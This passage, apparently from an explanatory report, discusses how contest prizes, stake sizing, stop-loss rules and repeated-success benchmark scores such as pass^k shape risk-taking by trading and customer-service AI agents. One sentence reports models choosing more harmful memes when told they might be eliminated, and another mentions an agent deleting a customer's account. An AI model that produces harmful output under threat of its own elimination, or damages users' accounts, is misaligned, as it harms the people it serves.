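| Rounds | Cautious agent | Aggressive agent, on average | Chance that its owner survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 95% |
| 10 | 100 | 114 | 60% |
| 20 | 200 | 183 | 36% |
| 50 | 500 | 263 | 8% |

The cautious agent earns more on average from the sixteenth round onwards. The aggressive agent's average total can't exceed 285, however long the contest lasts.

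Looking only at the survivors makes the aggressive agent seem better than it is. If 100 owners use it for ten rounds, about 60 end with 150 each, more than any cautious owner, and the other 40 drop out. Firms that copy the most successful survivors, much as Eriksen and Kvaløy's subjects followed the last winner, could make this mistake.

Staking too much on good gambles can also ruin an owner gradually. Suppose an agent puts its whole account into trades that are equally likely to gain 60% or lose 50%. Each trade gains 5% on average, but five wins and five losses turn a dollar into 33 cents. If the agent stakes only a tenth of the account each time, the same wins and losses turn a dollar into about $1.04. The owners of DXRG's vaults controlled the size of the stake with the trade-size slider. A platform could cap the stake instead, but that would also limit the gains of owners whose agents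 really were good.

In Nutz and Zhang's model, the risk of losing the whole stake makes players stop. This threat is much weaker for a firm whose owner can close it and start another. It can also increase risk-taking among those already close to failing. The athletes took more risk when they were about to be eliminated, and the models chose more harmful memes when told they might be eliminated. A client can make caution more valuable by offering repeat business and dropping any firm that fails badly, but firms with a lot of repeat business to lose may stop trying anything new.

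### Penalties, moderate prizes and loss limits

Organisers can also keep a contest and change its prizes. Suppose three contestants' results follow bell curves with the same average and standard deviation. If one contestant doubles its standard deviation, its chances of coming first and last each rise from 33% to 40%, while its chance of coming second falls to 20%. A prize for first place alone rewards the extra spread because second and last place earn the same.

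Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, proposed keeping the prize for first place and adding a penalty for last place. In the example, a $100 prize makes doubling the spread worth about $6, and a $100 penalty for last place cancels that gain. Both the prize and the penalty reward effort, because effort makes first place more likely and last place less likely. Gilpatric concluded that an organiser can control effort and risk separately, and allow more risk when it is useful, as in research tournaments.

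*Grind or Gamble?* tested this idea on 237 people in Copenhagen, in groups of three. Each subject imagined firing an old cannon and could pay to change the shot in two ways. Moving the cannon forward, which the researchers counted as effort, increased the average distance. Lengthening the barrel made both very long and very short shots more likely. Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes, all with the same total prize of 360 Danish kroner.

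| Prizes for first, second and third | Effort: predicted | Observed | Added spread: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Punishing only last place reduced the added spread by about 30% compared with winner-take-all, and effort hardly changed. The flattest prizes reduced the spread almost as much, but effort fell by about a fifth. But the effects on risk were small, because a shot could land up to 50 units either side of the average even with no added spread. The last-place penalty narrowed that range only from about 55.5 units under winner-take-all to 53.8. Subjects also kept buying some spread even when it cost them money and lowered their expected prize.

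The subjects who put in the most effort also tended to buy the most spread, so an organiser that excludes erratic contestants may lose its hardest workers. The researchers' model treats spread as pure waste, but in the contest among ten firms, the best answer averaged 10 when all of them played safe and about 16.3 when some gambled. A last-place penalty that stopped the gambling would lower the quality of that client's winning answer by more than a third, and it might also keep out firms that expect to come last.

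Hvide proposed giving the highest prize to the contestant with the most moderate output. An organiser could do this by setting a target and paying whoever lands closest to it. Suppose two contestants both average exactly the target, with a standard deviation of 10. If one doubles its standard deviation, its chance of winning the prize falls from 50% to 30%. If instead its average drops by 10, its chance falls to 36%, so it still has a reason to put in effort.

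A contestant whose average is 10 above the target also wins only 36% of the time, so the rule penalises excellent work as much as poor work. Hvide suggested that his result might explain workplace norms that promote mediocrity. The organiser must also know in advance what good output looks like. Such a prize might suit a firm running a call centre, but it would make no sense for a client looking for the best of ten answers.

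In Nutz and Zhang's model, flatter prizes make players stop sooner, which helps in a losing game. If the odds favour the players, stopping sooner lowers their average result, because they could still expect to gain by continuing.

An organiser can also limit how much contestants may lose. Kim and colleagues found that a suitable limit of this kind, called a "stop-loss" rule, can draw the greatest feasible effort from contestants. Suppose a contestant with an average of 10 wants to reach 20 through a fair gamble. If it can fall to 0, it succeeds half the time. If the rules stop it from falling below 8, it succeeds only one time in six, since it has less to stake. Trading platforms can enforce such a limit automatically, but the limit rules out any project that must lose a lot before it succeeds.

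### Scoring by repeated success

A leaderboard can reward reliability by counting only tasks that an agent completes every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this kind, called pass^k, for agents that handle customer requests. It is the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one succeeds. If an agent passes *c* of *n* trials on a task, the estimate of pass^k is

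C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. An agent that passes 18 of 20 trials scores 90% for one attempt and 72% for three in a row.

Suppose two agents both average 60% success. The first has a 60% chance on every task, while the second always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Over three attempts, the first succeeds at least once on 94% of tasks and every time on 22%. For the second, both figures are 60%. Yao and colleagues' results fell between these extremes. GPT-4o completed about 61% of shopping tasks on a single attempt and about 25% eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% eight times in a row.

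Newer models still show a gap between completing a task once and completing it every time. In *E-Bench* (2026), which gives no partial credit, Kimi K3 completed 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 58.8% all three times. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 83.0% and 57.6%. According to the *TAU-bench Airline* page of Princeton's HAL leaderboard, the leaderboard has stopped adding new models while its researchers work on measuring reliability.

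Some tasks test whether an agent knows when to stop. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got each of these tasks right either in all three attempts or in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more consistent on these tasks than on those where it should go ahead, while GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on them. On a third group, labelled "divert", 11 of 13 agents never got a task right in all three attempts, and the best did so only 11% of the time.

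Repeated-success scores have drawbacks too. They take many runs, and Li and colleagues needed 10,140 for each model. They also count every failure equally, so an agent that politely refuses a request scores the same as one that deletes the customer's account. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes a related criticism of single success rates, which can be the same for an agent that follows a consistent strategy and one that sometimes fails catastrophically. A client worried about large losses would need to measure the damage from failures as well as their number.

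The scores also encourage developers who want a high place on the leaderboard to perfect routine work and leave hard problems alone. An agent that improves from never solving a problem to solving it half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 times in a row, so its score barely moves. If it improves from 95% to 99% on a routine task, its chance rises from 36% to 82%. Yao and colleagues kept pass@k for tasks such as writing code, where tests can identify a correct answer, and proposed pass^k for customer service.
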